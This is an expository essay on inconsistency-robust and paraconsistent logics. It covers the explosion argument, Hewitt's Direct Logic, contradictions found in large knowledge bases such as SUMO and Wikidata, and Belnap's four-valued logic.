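# Inconsistency-Robust Logics: Reasoning in Large Systems That Contain Contradictions

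## Why one contradiction ruins classical reasoning

An inconsistency-robust logic is a set of rules for drawing conclusions from information that contains contradictions. The computer scientist Carl Hewitt coined the name. *Formalizing common sense reasoning for scalable inconsistency-robust information integration using Direct Logic* (Hewitt, 2008) is about large software systems, whose code, documentation and descriptions of how people use them contradict one another in many places. Nobody expects these contradictions to end. Logicians had already worked on the same problem for decades under the name paraconsistent logic. They object to classical logic, which is used in most mathematics and taught in nearly every university logic course, because it lets a reasoner derive any sentence from a single contradiction among the premises.

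The proposed remedies all address the same four-line argument. Some add truth values for conflicting information, others restrict a reasoner to consistent parts of the data, and Hewitt's system, Direct Logic, changes the rules of proof.

### Sentences, inferences and theories

Suppose a company's payroll office and security desk both write to one personnel database. Payroll has entered "Employee 12 is active". The security desk, which took back the employee's badge in March, has entered "Employee 12 is not active". We write A for the first sentence and ¬A ("not A") for the second, which is its negation. We also need two more connectives. A ∧ B ("A and B") is true when both parts are true, and A ∨ B ("A or B") is true when at least one part is true.

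A premise is a sentence that a reasoner starts from, and an inference is a step from premises to a conclusion. Logicians write the premises to the left of a turnstile, ⊢, and the conclusion to the right, so "A, B ⊢ A ∧ B" means that one may infer "A and B" from the premises A and B. A theory consists of a set of premises and everything that follows from them in a given logic. The theory of the personnel database is therefore much larger than the database, since it also includes every consequence of the entries.

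A theory is inconsistent when it contains both a sentence and its negation, and trivial when it contains every sentence of its language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* treats inconsistency as a structural feature that may deserve repair or study, and triviality as a sign that the theory has gone disastrously wrong. The personnel database became inconsistent when the second entry arrived, but whether it also became trivial depends on the logic used to reason from it.

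### Two derivations of explosion

In classical logic it did. Let B be any sentence at all, say "Employee 12 earns nine million euros a year".

1. A. (Premise, from payroll.)
2. ¬A. (Premise, from the security desk.)
3. A ∨ B. (From line 1, by disjunction introduction: if A holds, then "A or B" holds for any B.)
4. B. (From lines 3 and 2, by disjunctive syllogism: given "A or B" and "not A", infer B.)

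The argument doesn't depend on what B means, so it also proves "Employee 12 does not earn nine million euros a year". A program that answers queries by classical inference can therefore answer yes to every question and to its opposite. Logicians call the rule A, ¬A ⊢ B explosion, or *ex contradictione quodlibet* ("from a contradiction, anything").

A contradiction does this damage when a program draws inferences from what it stores. A simple look-up would only return the two conflicting entries and leave the user to resolve the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996, revised April 2026) adds that cleaning the data first doesn't guarantee safety, because no general algorithm detects logical falsehood. A contradiction that nobody has noticed can still produce spurious answers.

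The second derivation uses proof by contradiction and does not use "or". In a proof by contradiction, a reasoner supposes something, reaches a contradiction and concludes that the supposition is false.

1. A. (Premise.)
2. ¬A. (Premise.)
3. Suppose ¬B.
4. A ∧ ¬A. (From lines 1 and 2, with the supposition still in force.)
5. ¬¬B. (From lines 3 and 4, by proof by contradiction.)
6. B. (From line 5, by cancelling the double negation.)

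The contradiction was already in the premises and does not depend on the supposition at line 3, but the classical rule still lets a reasoner reject ¬B because of it. Disallowing the last step helps only a little. A reasoner who supposes B at line 3 instead gets ¬B at line 5, for any B, and so can still prove that Employee 12 has no pension rights, has no desk and never joined the company. Such a logic technically avoids explosion, since only negated sentences follow from the contradiction, but it would be no use to the personnel office.

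Explosion follows from the classical definition of validity, on which an inference is valid when no possible case makes the premises true and the conclusion false. No case makes both A and ¬A true, so the inference from them to any B has no counterexample. A defender can regard explosion as a harmless by-product of a good definition, but Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap thought it discredited the definition. They founded relevant logic, which requires a connection of meaning between premises and conclusion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that a mathematics journal would reject a proof by explosion because its steps give no reason to believe the result. The same article repeats an example from Mark Colyvan, a very short proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Russell's set of all sets that are not members of themselves both is and is not a member of itself, so by explosion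 the hypothesis is true. In 2008, with the hypothesis still open, Colyvan pointed out that no one had claimed this proof.

Absurd conclusions can also have causes other than contradiction, and one of Hewitt's own examples shows how easily the causes are confused. In Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, the regulations make the airman Yossarian both obliged to fly and exempt from flying. Hewitt writes them out in classical logic, adds that the moon has no obligation to fly, and derives that the moon flies an aircraft. This derivation needs only two of the rules, that whoever is sane is obliged to fly and that whoever is neither obliged nor flying is sane. The moon is not obliged, so by the first rule it is not sane. If it did not fly either, the second rule would make it sane, so it must fly. The derivation does not involve Yossarian, and its premises are consistent with one another. The absurdity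 comes from applying a rule about airmen to the moon. Hewitt states that Direct Logic blocks the conclusion, yet these steps need little beyond contraposition, the usual exchange of "and" and "or" under negation, and disjunctive syllogism, all of which Hewitt lists among the inferences that Direct Logic keeps. In explosion proper, the absurdity comes from a conflict between premises, each of which may be sensible alone.

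### Which rule to give up

The first derivation depends on disjunction introduction, disjunctive syllogism, and the freedom to chain inferences by using the conclusion of one as a premise of the next. A logic without explosion must give up at least one of these. It must also restrict proof by contradiction, because the second derivation uses none of the rules for "or".

Most paraconsistent logicians, including the designers of the best-known logics with extra truth values, drop disjunctive syllogism. They do so because the rule assumes that ¬A rules out A, so that "A or B" can be true only if B is. In the database example, the derivation gets "A or B" from A alone, and A is still in the database alongside ¬A, so there is no reason to accept B.

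A logic that gives up disjunctive syllogism also loses modus ponens, the step from A and "if A then B" to B, if it keeps the classical conditional. Classical logic treats "if A then B" as shorthand for "not A, or B", which makes modus ponens a form of disjunctive syllogism. Suppose the database holds the rule "if Employee 12 is active, the badge opens the front door". Without modus ponens, no program can use that rule and the payroll entry to conclude that the badge opens the door. In *The Power of Naive Truth*, Field treats explosion, disjunctive syllogism and modus ponens for this conditional as equivalent in the paper's three-valued setting. A logician who rejects disjunctive syllogism therefore has to supply an "if" that isn't built from "not" and "or", or do without one.

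Direct Logic keeps disjunctive syllogism but gives up disjunction introduction, the step from A to "A or B". This looks like the stranger choice, since hardly any inference seems safer. It also affects ordinary queries. Someone who asks for all staff who are active or on leave wants Employee 12 on the list if the database says "Employee 12 is active", but that rule is no longer available to derive "Employee 12 is active or on leave" from the entry.

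The remaining possibility is to accept both rules but deny that their results always combine. Line 3 follows from line 1, and line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3, but line 4 does not follow from lines 1 and 2. Mathematicians and programmers both depend on storing a result and building on it later, but under this approach they could safely reuse a stored conclusion only after checking the premises behind it.

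An early system by the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski also limits disjunctive syllogism, though indirectly. Jaśkowski modelled reasoning on a discussion among people who disagree, and refused the step from A and B to A ∧ B when the two come from different speakers. A and ¬A can then both stand without yielding A ∧ ¬A, from which every sentence may still follow. Disjunctive syllogism works when one speaker says "A or B, and not A", but fails when one speaker says "A or B" and another says "not A".

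A logician can restrict proof by contradiction by requiring that the supposition contribute to the contradiction. In the 2014 revision, Hewitt drops the classical rule and keeps a version in which the supposition must lead to the contradiction by a strong form of implication. Hewitt says that restoring the classical rule turns the system into classical logic.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

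A paraconsistent logic is any logic in which explosion fails. These logics have little else in common. Many even retain the law of non-contradiction, ¬(A ∧ ¬A), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. To deny explosion is to make a claim about which inferences are valid. This claim is often made alongside two others, one about theories and one about the world.

The claim about theories is that some inconsistent ones are useful and worth reasoning from. The Stanford article's example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which an electron circles the nucleus without radiating energy, although Maxwell's equations, which were part of the same theory, require an accelerating electron to radiate. Physicists did not infer every claim about electrons from this contradiction. The article concludes that their reasoning was arguably paraconsistent. The "arguably" is warranted because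 the episode shows that they did not use explosion, but not whether they used a weaker logic or used classical logic and kept certain premises apart. Harman (1984) gives the classical logician another way out by separating proof from reasoning, which is a procedure for changing one's view and may consist in giving up an old belief. Someone who finds that they believe both A and ¬A can then grant that B follows and decline to believe it.

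Dialetheism, the claim about the world, is the view that some contradictions are true. Its standard candidate is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it is not true, and not true if it is. Dialetheists need a paraconsistent logic, because with explosion a single true contradiction would make every sentence true. Tanaka regards that position, called trivialism, as rationally unacceptable if anything is. But a person can reject explosion without being a dialetheist. Anderson and Belnap rejected it outright and held that no contradiction is true. Likewise, nobody in the personnel office thinks that Employee 12 is both active and not active. Somebody made a mistake or forgot an update, and the office needs sensible answers until the record is fixed. Work on databases and software can therefore rely on the first two claims without taking a position on dialetheism.

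### Jaśkowski's requirements and Feferman's doubt

According to the Stanford article, explosion became standard only with the mathematical logic of Boole, Frege and Russell, and no one in antiquity seems to have endorsed it. William of Soissons found the four-line argument for it in the twelfth century, and the Cologne School answered the argument in the late fifteenth by rejecting disjunctive syllogism. The argument is now named after C. I. Lewis, who gave it its modern form. Early Russian work by Vasil'év and Orlov on logics without explosion went unnoticed. Perzanowski (1999), in *Fifty Years of Parainconsistent Logics*, dates the subject from 19 March 1948, when Jaśkowski read a paper to the scientific society in Toruń. Florencio Asenjo in Argentina and Newton da Costa in Brazil independently took up the problem within a few years, and Francisco Miró Quesada coined the word "paraconsistent"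 in 1976.

*A propositional calculus for inconsistent deductive systems* (Jaśkowski, 1948) sets three requirements for a logic of inconsistent systems. The logic should not always make such a system trivial ("overfilling" in the English translation), it should be rich enough for practical inference, and it should have an intuitive justification. Hewitt quotes these requirements as the starting goal of the Direct Logic programme, and they are the test for every logic considered below.

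The three requirements are not equally easy to apply. Krawczyk (2026), in *Revisiting Jaśkowski's Criterion*, calls the first somewhat mechanical, since one checks whether explosion fails. A logic with no rules of inference passes it, and so does the logic described above in which a contradiction yields every negated sentence. The second requirement excludes both, though how much inference counts as practical depends on the task. For the personnel database, a reasonable minimum is that a rule about badges should still apply to employees whose records contain no conflict. The third requires a reason for dropping a rule besides blocking explosion. Jaśkowski acknowledged that it is hard to reach objective verdicts on the second and third, but his 1947 essay, which Krawczyk translates in part, explains why that need not be a defect. He thought choosing a logic was like deciding whether to build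 a bridge. Calculation can show that a design will meet given requirements of strength and price, but not that anyone must build it.

Da Costa's rival list of 1974 is more definite. He requires that the law of non-contradiction not be valid, that explosion fail, that the logic extend easily to "all" and "some", and that it keep as much of classical logic as the first condition allows. He does not require an intuitive justification. Researchers have used his list more than Jaśkowski's, as Krawczyk complains. His first condition would rule out the many paraconsistent logics that retain the law of non-contradiction.

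The logician Solomon Feferman raised the best-known doubt about the second requirement. In *Axioms for Determinateness and Truth* (2008), he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had determined whether such logics account for "sustained ordinary reasoning" in everyday talk, mathematics and the sciences. Hewitt quotes the remark but inserts "inconsistency robust" in brackets before "logics". Feferman made the complaint repeatedly, and Field describes it as one about the non-classical logics that some philosophers adopt for theories of truth. In some of those logics, explosion holds but excluded middle, the principle that "A or not A" holds for every A, fails. The worry still applies to inconsistency-robust logics. It is usually easy to stand outside a weak logic and work out which inferences are valid in it, but a long argument is harder if the reasoner has to step outside at every line to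 check that a familiar move is still allowed.

In *Truth Without Detachment*, Beall (2012) treats it as uncontroversial that the familiar non-classical theories of truth face this challenge at first sight, and takes the dispute to be about how to meet it. Beall suggests keeping the logic weak and letting principles from outside logic guide what a reasoner accepts. Field identifies a large "classical core" of sentences, within which every classical step is available, but concedes that Feferman's point still holds outside it. Field can describe that core in advance because the theory is built on arithmetic, where the trouble comes from sentences about truth and the axioms can specify which sentences are safe. To use the same approach, the keeper of the personnel database would first have to find out which records are free of conflict.

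## Contradictions in large systems and what a reasoner should do about them

The keeper of the personnel database must decide what counts as a conflict before searching for one. Two entries that differ may both be true. If payroll's "active" describes February and the security desk's "not active" describes April, Employee 12 left in between. In *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026) look for mismatches between Wikipedia's tables and Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. They separate direct conflicts, the only mismatches that can yield both A and ¬A, from differences of detail, changes over time and facts that Wikidata lacks.

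For a logician, a large system contains a contradiction when the sentences its parts assert, interpreted consistently and as describing the same time, together imply a sentence and its negation. No two of those sentences need to conflict. Take "Employee 12 is active", "every active employee has a badge" and "Employee 12 has no badge". Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. Nuseibeh, Easterbrook and Russo work through such a case for software specifications in *Making Inconsistency Respectable in Software Development* and conclude that comparing documents two at a time cannot establish that the whole set is consistent.

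Their own definition of inconsistency is much wider and covers any set of descriptions that "does not obey some relationship that is prescribed to hold" among them. A project whose programmers start coding before the review board has approved the requirements is inconsistent in this sense, although nobody has asserted a sentence and its negation. The wide definition is useful to engineers, but explosion is a danger only when a system is inconsistent in the logician's sense.

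### Clashes, violations, ontologies and bugs

A clash between code, documentation and use cases (descriptions of what people do with the software) is rarely expressed in logic at first, so somebody has to translate it before it can count as a contradiction. Nuseibeh and colleagues give the example of a library system whose designers made "user" and "borrower" synonyms in one document. The user actions in the help manual must then match the borrower actions in the requirements. If they differ, the contradiction involves all three documents, and it disappears if the designers stop treating the two words as synonyms.

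Sometimes the translation already exists, as with PROV-O, a formal vocabulary for recording where data came from, which the web standards body W3C publishes with worked examples. *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology* (2024) describes a test that loaded all 312 individuals from those examples into an automatic reasoner. Two of the examples contradicted PROV-O. In one conflict, an act of publication counted as both an activity and an entity, which PROV-O does not allow.

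A database constraint is a condition that entries should meet, but an entry can violate one and still be true. In Wikidata, the animal Max has *The Mask* as a "notable work". Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald regard this entry as valid in *WiCleanData* (2026), but it breaks a constraint because the list of things that may have notable works omits individual animals. The violation is a contradiction only if a reasoner takes the constraint as a premise about the world. An editor can instead treat the violation as a reason to check both the entry and the constraint.

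An ontology is a formal theory of what kinds of things there are and how they relate. Its developers write it in a logical language from the start, so it needs no such interpretation. If a prover derives both A and ¬A from the axioms, the ontology is inconsistent in exactly the sense of the previous section.

An ordinary bug is a fault in what a program does. Suppose a payroll program pays somebody twice in a month. A logical description of its behaviour contradicts the specification only once someone has written down that each employee receives one salary a month. Many bugs are therefore potential contradictions, but programmers can usually fix them without a logic of inconsistency.

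### Hewitt's claim and Chow's questions

Carl Hewitt (2013), in *"Hidden" contradictions*, a thread on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, wrote that inconsistencies pervade large software systems and cause "bridges to fall down" with alarming regularity. He referred readers to the Risks Forum, a newsgroup about computer-related risks, for these disasters. Hewitt expected the inconsistencies to stay because developers' efforts to prevent them, and to find and remove them systematically, had not been very successful.

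The next day, the mathematician Timothy Chow asked which cases Hewitt meant, since he had skimmed the forum's file and could not identify them. He also asked what an "inconsistency" in a large software system is, if it is not the same as a "bug", and guessed that Hewitt had formal specifications in mind. Hewitt answered that formalizing inconsistencies would help with computer processing and with analysing the arguments behind them, and that believers in formal methods cannot call something a bug and do nothing more about it. Chow (2013) did not disagree, but called the answer a non sequitur and repeated both questions. Chow was right, since Hewitt had given neither an example nor a definition.

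Hewitt could have partly answered the question about meaning by pointing Chow to the 2008 paper on Direct Logic, which he had linked to on the list a day earlier in a reply to someone else. The paper locates the contradictions among code, documentation and use cases. Knowing where to look still doesn't settle when a mismatch between a manual and a program becomes a pair A and ¬A, and the claim that contradictions are everywhere depends on how freely one makes that translation.

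Another participant, Hamilton (2013), doubted that logic was the right tool at all. Hamilton described conflicting records as claims about a changing world, mixed up with time, belief and error, and thought it a category mistake to make a system of logic responsible for them. Hamilton still saw value in a formal or heuristic inference system for such data, but thought it would probably not be a logic in the ordinary sense. Hewitt wanted to build something similar, so their disagreement is partly about whether to call such a system a logic.

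The software engineering literature already contained a better answer to the question about disasters. Nuseibeh and colleagues discuss the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from Ariane 4. Under Ariane 4's safety requirements, the software had to handle every exception (an error signal during a calculation), but the developers had switched off the handling of some to save memory and time. They knew about this conflict, analysed it, and concluded correctly that one of the unhandled exceptions, an overflow, would never occur on Ariane 4. Nobody repeated the analysis for Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory, and the overflow occurred.

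This disaster involved a contradiction between requirement and code, but it gives little support to the case for a new logic. The engineers relied on a consistent argument with a premise that was true of the old rocket but false of the new one. No one inferred anything from the contradiction itself.

### How many contradictions people have found

The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, or SUMO, is a large hand-written theory of everyday and specialist concepts. Its 2010 release was thought to be consistent until theorem provers in a competition showed that it wasn't. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues (2017) searched a file of 55,588 formulas from that release for contradictions. Because a prover searches poorly in a theory this large, they picked a symbol, collected formulas that help to define it, and gave the prover E three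 seconds to derive a contradiction from them. They did this for 48,600 overlapping subsets.

E found 653 of the subsets inconsistent, and the proofs used 67 different sets of conflicting axioms. All 67 sets contained the same faulty axiom, a definition of the union of two classes that used the relation "instance" where it needed "member". After removing it, the team found no more contradictions. The file therefore had 653 contradictions, 67, or one, depending on whether one counts inconsistent subsets, sets of conflicting axioms, or faulty axioms. E also ran out of time on about 85 percent of the subsets, so the failure to find more contradictions is only weak evidence that the repaired theory is consistent.

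SUMO later grew to about 80,000 hand-written statements, which become more than two million formulas when translated for theorem provers. Pease and Schulz (2022), in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory*, report that its developers have regularly found contradictions over two decades, typically just a few each year. The proof of a recent one took 120 steps. One axiom implied that anything located in an air stream is a gas. The prover applied it to the United Nations, through a chain of inferences involving cyclones in the Southern Ocean, but other axioms imply that the United Nations cannot be a gas. The repair replaced "located in" with "part of", since a bird can be in an air stream without being a gas.

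Schulz and colleagues also found two inconsistencies in a fragment of OpenCyc, a common-sense knowledge base. They found none in a translation of the Mizar library of formal mathematics, from which they generated 286,614 test files. Every theorem in Mizar has passed a proof checker, whereas most of SUMO and OpenCyc consists of axioms that their writers added without proof.

Wikidata contributors can state that two classes are disjoint, meaning that nothing belongs to both. In *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024) extracted 7,027 such pairs and in August 2024 counted 10,037,375 violations, nearly all of them individual items that belonged to both classes of a pair. Because an error high in the classification spreads to everything below it, they looked for the most general class at fault in each case and found 14,480 "culprits". Of these, 10,753 were below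 "gene", which contributors had used for both an abstract sequence of data and a physical molecule. Removing the links that make genes abstract would clear most of them. Doğan and Patel-Schneider conclude that at most 3,728 separate mistakes caused the ten million violations.

In the newest count for Wikidata, from 2026, Peng and colleagues found about 6 million violations of its constraints on which kinds of thing may have a given property. Many of these are valid facts that violate a constraint because the constraint is incomplete, so the count doesn't measure false entries. It also isn't evidence that Wikidata has improved since 2024, because the two studies count different things. The team built a version without any type violations by cleaning the classification and the constraints and then dropping whatever still did not fit, which removed about 7 percent of the facts they had extracted.

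*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the rate of inconsistency in a large body of ordinary prose, the English Wikipedia of November 2024. A language-model tool checked 700 sampled facts and flagged 44 as possibly inconsistent with something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. Human checkers confirmed 23, or about 3.3 percent of the sample, with a margin of 1.7 points either way. The true rate may be higher because the tool can miss conflicts.

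These figures support part of Hewitt's claim. Contradictions are common wherever many people write without a proof checker, and new ones can be expected as experts change how they model a subject. *Inconsistency Monitoring in a Large Scientific Knowledge Base* (Chaudhri, Katragadda et al., 2014) explains that these changes can leave an old and a new approach side by side in a knowledge base. But SUMO's maintainers repair the contradictions they find, and in Wikidata one repair can remove thousands of violations. "Permanently inconsistent" therefore fits these systems if it means that some contradiction is always likely to be present, but less well if it means that particular contradictions cannot be removed.

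### What engineers do with a contradiction

Someone who finds a contradiction does not have to remove it. Nuseibeh and colleagues describe five options: resolve it, ignore it, defer it, circumvent it or ameliorate it. The choice depends on how much work a repair would take and what harm the conflict might do. Correcting SUMO's definition of union resolved a contradiction with little work. The Ariane 4 developers ignored a conflict, which was reasonable as long as the rocket stayed the same.

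The other options also come from practice, including studies of NASA projects. In a specification of about 300 pages for the International Space Station, a flowchart no longer matched the text it illustrated. Reviews of the document could raise several hundred issues at a time, and redrawing the chart was not worth the effort, so the developers added a note that the text was authoritative. This is an example of amelioration, because the note reduced the risk without removing the conflict, and readers kept a useful overview.

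A deep-space probe had two processors. If a fault occurred within three seconds of the end of a critical sequence, the backup was supposed to repeat the last part of the sequence, but by then the backup had already suspended itself. A pause at the end of each sequence would solve the problem. No one had written the sequences yet, so the analysts recommended deferring the decision and recorded that someone must return to it.

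Circumventing a conflict means changing or suspending the rule that produces it. Wikidata's contributors had divided vehicles into land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft, with no overlap, and a seaplane breaks that rule. Doğan and Patel-Schneider would rather drop the division than reclassify the seaplane.

All of this assumes that someone has noticed the conflict. Nuseibeh and colleagues argue that undetected inconsistencies cause the most problems, but that even detected ones can be disputed. Developers told them that a reported inconsistency rested on a wrong assumption, did not matter, or had already been fixed. These responses were sometimes face-saving and sometimes led to a better model, and the researchers found it hard to tell which.

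The computer scientist Don Perlis goes further and treats a detected contradiction as useful information. *Sources of, and exploiting, inconsistency* gives the example of a man who sees his wife drive past in her car, although he believes the car is at the repair shop. The contradiction prompts him to check the licence plate, which shows that it is a different car. In another example, a robot has a lock's combination on a piece of paper, but the lock will not open. The robot believes that the paper has a certain number on it, that this number is the lock's combination, and that the combination opens the lock, but it now also believes that the number does not open the lock. This conflict gives the robot grounds to doubt that the number is the combination, try it again, and then try similar numbers.

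Perlis criticizes formal studies of belief change for normally accepting new information as true and revising older beliefs to fit it. In everyday life, new information is often wrong. A reader who finds Mars described as the first planet concludes that the reporter made a mistake. Perlis also objects to setting new information aside until someone has checked it, because the check relies on existing beliefs, which are equally in doubt, and because nobody knows which items to hold back until a conflict appears. While a conflict remains unresolved, the reasoner should keep thinking but draw no further conclusions from the two conflicting beliefs.

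This advice is sensible for contradictions that someone can see. But Perlis admits that a household robot fresh from the factory will probably have inconsistent beliefs buried so deep that its designers missed them. SUMO's axioms about air streams were inconsistent in this way, and a reasoner gets no signal of a contradiction that is 120 steps away.

### Would explosion oblige a reasoner to believe everything?

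Perlis's reasoner stops drawing conclusions from a contradiction, whereas in classical logic every statement follows from one. Some philosophers think this discredits classical logic. The simplest form of their argument follows.

1. Some reasoners have inconsistent beliefs.
2. Inconsistent beliefs imply every sentence. (Explosion.)
3. A reasoner ought to believe whatever their beliefs imply.
4. Hence some reasoners ought to believe every sentence, for instance that the moon is made of cheese.
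5. Nobody ought to believe that merely because some of their other beliefs conflict.

Lines 4 and 5 cannot both hold, and the argument is that explosion is responsible for the conflict. Line 1 is hard to deny, even when applied to careful thinkers. The logician Gottlob Frege believed an inconsistent set of axioms until Bertrand Russell wrote to point out the contradiction. An author who stands by every sentence in a book, but also believes from experience that the book must contain a mistake, has inconsistent beliefs and seems perfectly reasonable.

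Line 3 is the weak point. Harman distinguishes proof from reasoning, and on that distinction someone whose beliefs imply something absurd may do better to give up one of those beliefs than to accept the absurdity. Sgaravatti (2025), in *Explosion and Reasoning*, notes that line 3 would require someone with irrational beliefs to become more irrational for the sake of consistency. This objection doesn't depend on the beliefs being contradictory, so line 3 fails even for a reasoner whose beliefs are consistent.

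Opponents of explosion have since weakened line 3. In the version that Sgaravatti examines, reasoners have a *defeasible* reason, one that other considerations can outweigh, to believe any consequence of their beliefs. Mark Pinder combines this with the premise that people with inconsistent beliefs still have no reason to believe certain sentences. Given explosion, the two premises conflict. Colin Caret instead points out that scientists use inconsistent theories without inferring everything from them, and argues that the best explanation is that not everything follows.

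Sgaravatti replies that even the weakened premise is stronger than it looks, because it combines two views. The first is that simply having a belief gives one some reason to keep it. The second is that such reasons extend to every logical consequence, whether or not one has noticed it. Harman accepted the first view but rejected the second, and Sgaravatti knows of no one who has explicitly defended both together.

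If we grant the premise anyway, the staff of the personnel office have a reason to believe that Employee 12 earns nine million euros. Sgaravatti calls this reason inert because any attempt to use it fails. To base a belief on an argument, a person needs some grasp of the argument's form. Anyone who grasps the form of an explosive argument can see that the same premises would support the opposite conclusion equally well, and so has no ground for believing either. This also answers Caret. Scientists avoid explosive inferences because the method is highly unreliable, and this explanation holds whether or not explosion is valid.

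Sgaravatti prefers to reject the weakened premise altogether and suggests replacing it with the principle that reasoners have defeasible reason to believe whatever follows from any *consistent* part of their beliefs. The payroll entry and the rule about badges then give the office a reason to think that Employee 12's badge opens the door, but no consistent part of its beliefs gives it a reason to believe in the nine million euros. I think this reply succeeds against the argument as stated, because a person can accept explosion as a fact about what follows from a contradiction without ever acting on it.

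Its weakness lies in a case that Sgaravatti considers and sets aside, where the reasoning is so complex that people use a contradiction without noticing. Sgaravatti says it would not then be absurd to credit them with a reason for the conclusion, since from their own point of view they have deduced it from justified premises. That is a fair judgement of the reasoner, but it does not help anyone who has to rely on the conclusion.

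A different Hewitt, the philosopher Simon Hewitt, takes a more radical view. Most paraconsistent logicians hold that only some things follow from a contradiction. From A and ¬A, for example, one may still infer A. Simon Hewitt's *Need anything follow from a contradiction?* (2022) defends the older view, which Boethius and Abelard held in the Middle Ages, that nothing follows. He keeps the classical rules but adds that once a proof has both A and ¬A on separate lines, and neither depends on a temporary supposition, the proof must stop and nobody may cite it for anything. The four-line derivation of explosion then ends after line 2.

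The justification comes from what people do when they argue. Simon Hewitt adopts the account on which to assert ¬A is to deny A. No one can coherently assert and deny the same thing, so a speaker committed to both has no coherent position to argue from. Hewitt illustrates this with Marian, a prodigy who writes proofs all day and one day happens to pick a sentence and its negation as premises. Being "no mere mechanical theorem prover", Marian sees that no speaker could argue from them, and stops.

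The paper claims only that this view can answer the standard arguments for explosion, and its author concedes that the stopping rule needs refinement. The rule's advantage for the personnel office is that proofs about other employees would go on as before, while a proof that ran into both entries about Employee 12 would end with no conclusion about anyone's salary. The drawback is that such a proof could not yield even the harmless conclusion that one of the two departments should check its records. Like Sgaravatti's defence of explosion, the rule also depends on a reasoner who recognises a contradiction on reaching it.

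### Why an automatic prover is exposed

Most automatic provers for classical logic work by refutation. To prove a conjecture B, the program adds ¬B to the axioms and searches for a contradiction. If it finds one, it reports that B is a theorem. When the axioms are themselves inconsistent, the program can find a contradiction without using ¬B, and so can report any B as a theorem. Harman's reasoner would stop and give up an axiom, but the prover has no such step because it is designed to establish what follows from the axioms, and in classical logic B does follow.

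That is why Carl Hewitt advised on the mailing list against using resolution, a standard refutation method, on large software systems. The danger grows as provers improve. According to Pease and Schulz, SUMO's deep contradictions were found because better provers could follow longer chains of reasoning. A weak prover is safer on an inconsistent theory only because it tends to run out of time before reaching the contradiction.

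Yet the advice goes too far, because users can catch many empty proofs without changing the logic. Most leading provers output the steps of each proof, and Pease and Schulz check whether the negated conjecture is among them. If it is not, the prover has derived a contradiction from the axioms alone, the "proof" of B is worthless, and someone should repair the theory. If it is, they accept the result on the assumption that the axioms used in that proof are consistent. The check does not establish this assumption, but one proof uses far fewer axioms than SUMO contains, so a person can examine them. Pease and Schulz report that people used SUMO productively and accurately before some of its contradictions were discovered.

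Another check is to test the negation of a hypothesis as well. If a prover can refute both B and ¬B when it adds each to the premises, the premises are inconsistent, and neither result is evidence for or against B. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a language model that learned to do this when trained to work with the automatic solver Z3. Given twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people, the model tested a hypothesis and its negation, found both impossible, and then tested the premises alone to confirm that they were inconsistent. Before this training, the same model had spent ten turns rewriting its input to the solver and making the same kinds of error.

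In a second problem, the trained model got the same result in both directions. It did not at first infer that the answer was "uncertain", but it identified the result as a sign of a contradiction and confirmed this by testing the premises alone. Checks like this can show a user that a particular answer is worthless, but they do not supply a better one, so the personnel office would still not know whether the badge opens the door.

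## Logics with extra truth values for conflicting information

The personnel office needs a logic that accepts both entries about Employee 12 and still gives useful answers. In 1977 the relevance logician Nuel Belnap designed such a logic for a computer that answers questions from stored facts. In his scenario, as retold in *Multiple-valued Logics*, several agents supply the facts, and each is usually reliable but occasionally wrong. One agent may therefore report a sentence as true and another later report it as false. The computer cannot tell which agent made the mistake.

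Belnap's solution was to have the computer reason from a record of the reports. For each sentence, the computer stores whether anyone has reported it true and, separately, whether anyone has reported it false.

### Belnap's four values

Two separate yes-or-no entries allow four combinations, and Belnap treated each combination as a truth value. Suppose the personnel database has received these reports:

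| Sentence | Payroll | Security desk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 12 is active | true | false | *both* |
| Employee 12 is on leave | no report | no report | *neither* |
| Employee 7 is active | true | no report | *true* |
| Employee 7 is on leave | false | no report | *false* |

*Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) treats the values as the accounts a source can give of a statement. Because the values describe reports, a clerk can store *both* for Employee 12 without believing that anyone is active and inactive at once. Later reports can change a statement's value from *neither* to *true* or *false*, and from there to *both*, but never back, because the scheme has no way to withdraw a report.

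The values of longer sentences follow from rules that Michael Dunn formulated and that Beall (2016), in *There is no logical negation*, also uses:

- ¬A is told true if A is told false, and told false if A is told true.
- A ∧ B is told true if both parts are told true, and told false if at least one part is told false.
- A ∨ B is told true if at least one part is told true, and told false if both parts are told false.

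These are the classical rules. The only novelty is that a sentence may now satisfy both halves of a rule, or neither half. Negation swaps *true* and *false* and leaves *both* and *neither* unchanged. For "and", the rules give this table:

| ∧ | *true* | *both* | *neither* | *false* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***true*** | *true* | *both* | *neither* | *false* |
| ***both*** | *both* | *both* | *false* | *false* |
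| ***neither*** | *neither* | *false* | *neither* | *false* |
| ***false*** | *false* | *false* | *false* | *false* |

For "or", they give this one:

| ∨ | *true* | *both* | *neither* | *false* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***true*** | *true* | *true* | *true* | *true* |
| ***both*** | *true* | *both* | *true* | *both* |
| ***neither*** | *true* | *true* | *neither* | *neither* |
| ***false*** | *true* | *both* | *neither* | *false* |

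The entries that combine *both* with *neither* look odd, but they follow from the reports in the database. In "Employee 12 is active and on leave", the first half has the value *both* and the second has the value *neither*. The security desk has reported the first half false, so the whole sentence is told false. Nobody has reported the second half true, so the whole sentence is not told true, and its value is *false*. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026), which checks these algebraic facts in the proof assistant Lean, describes this as a pessimistic way to resolve the combination.

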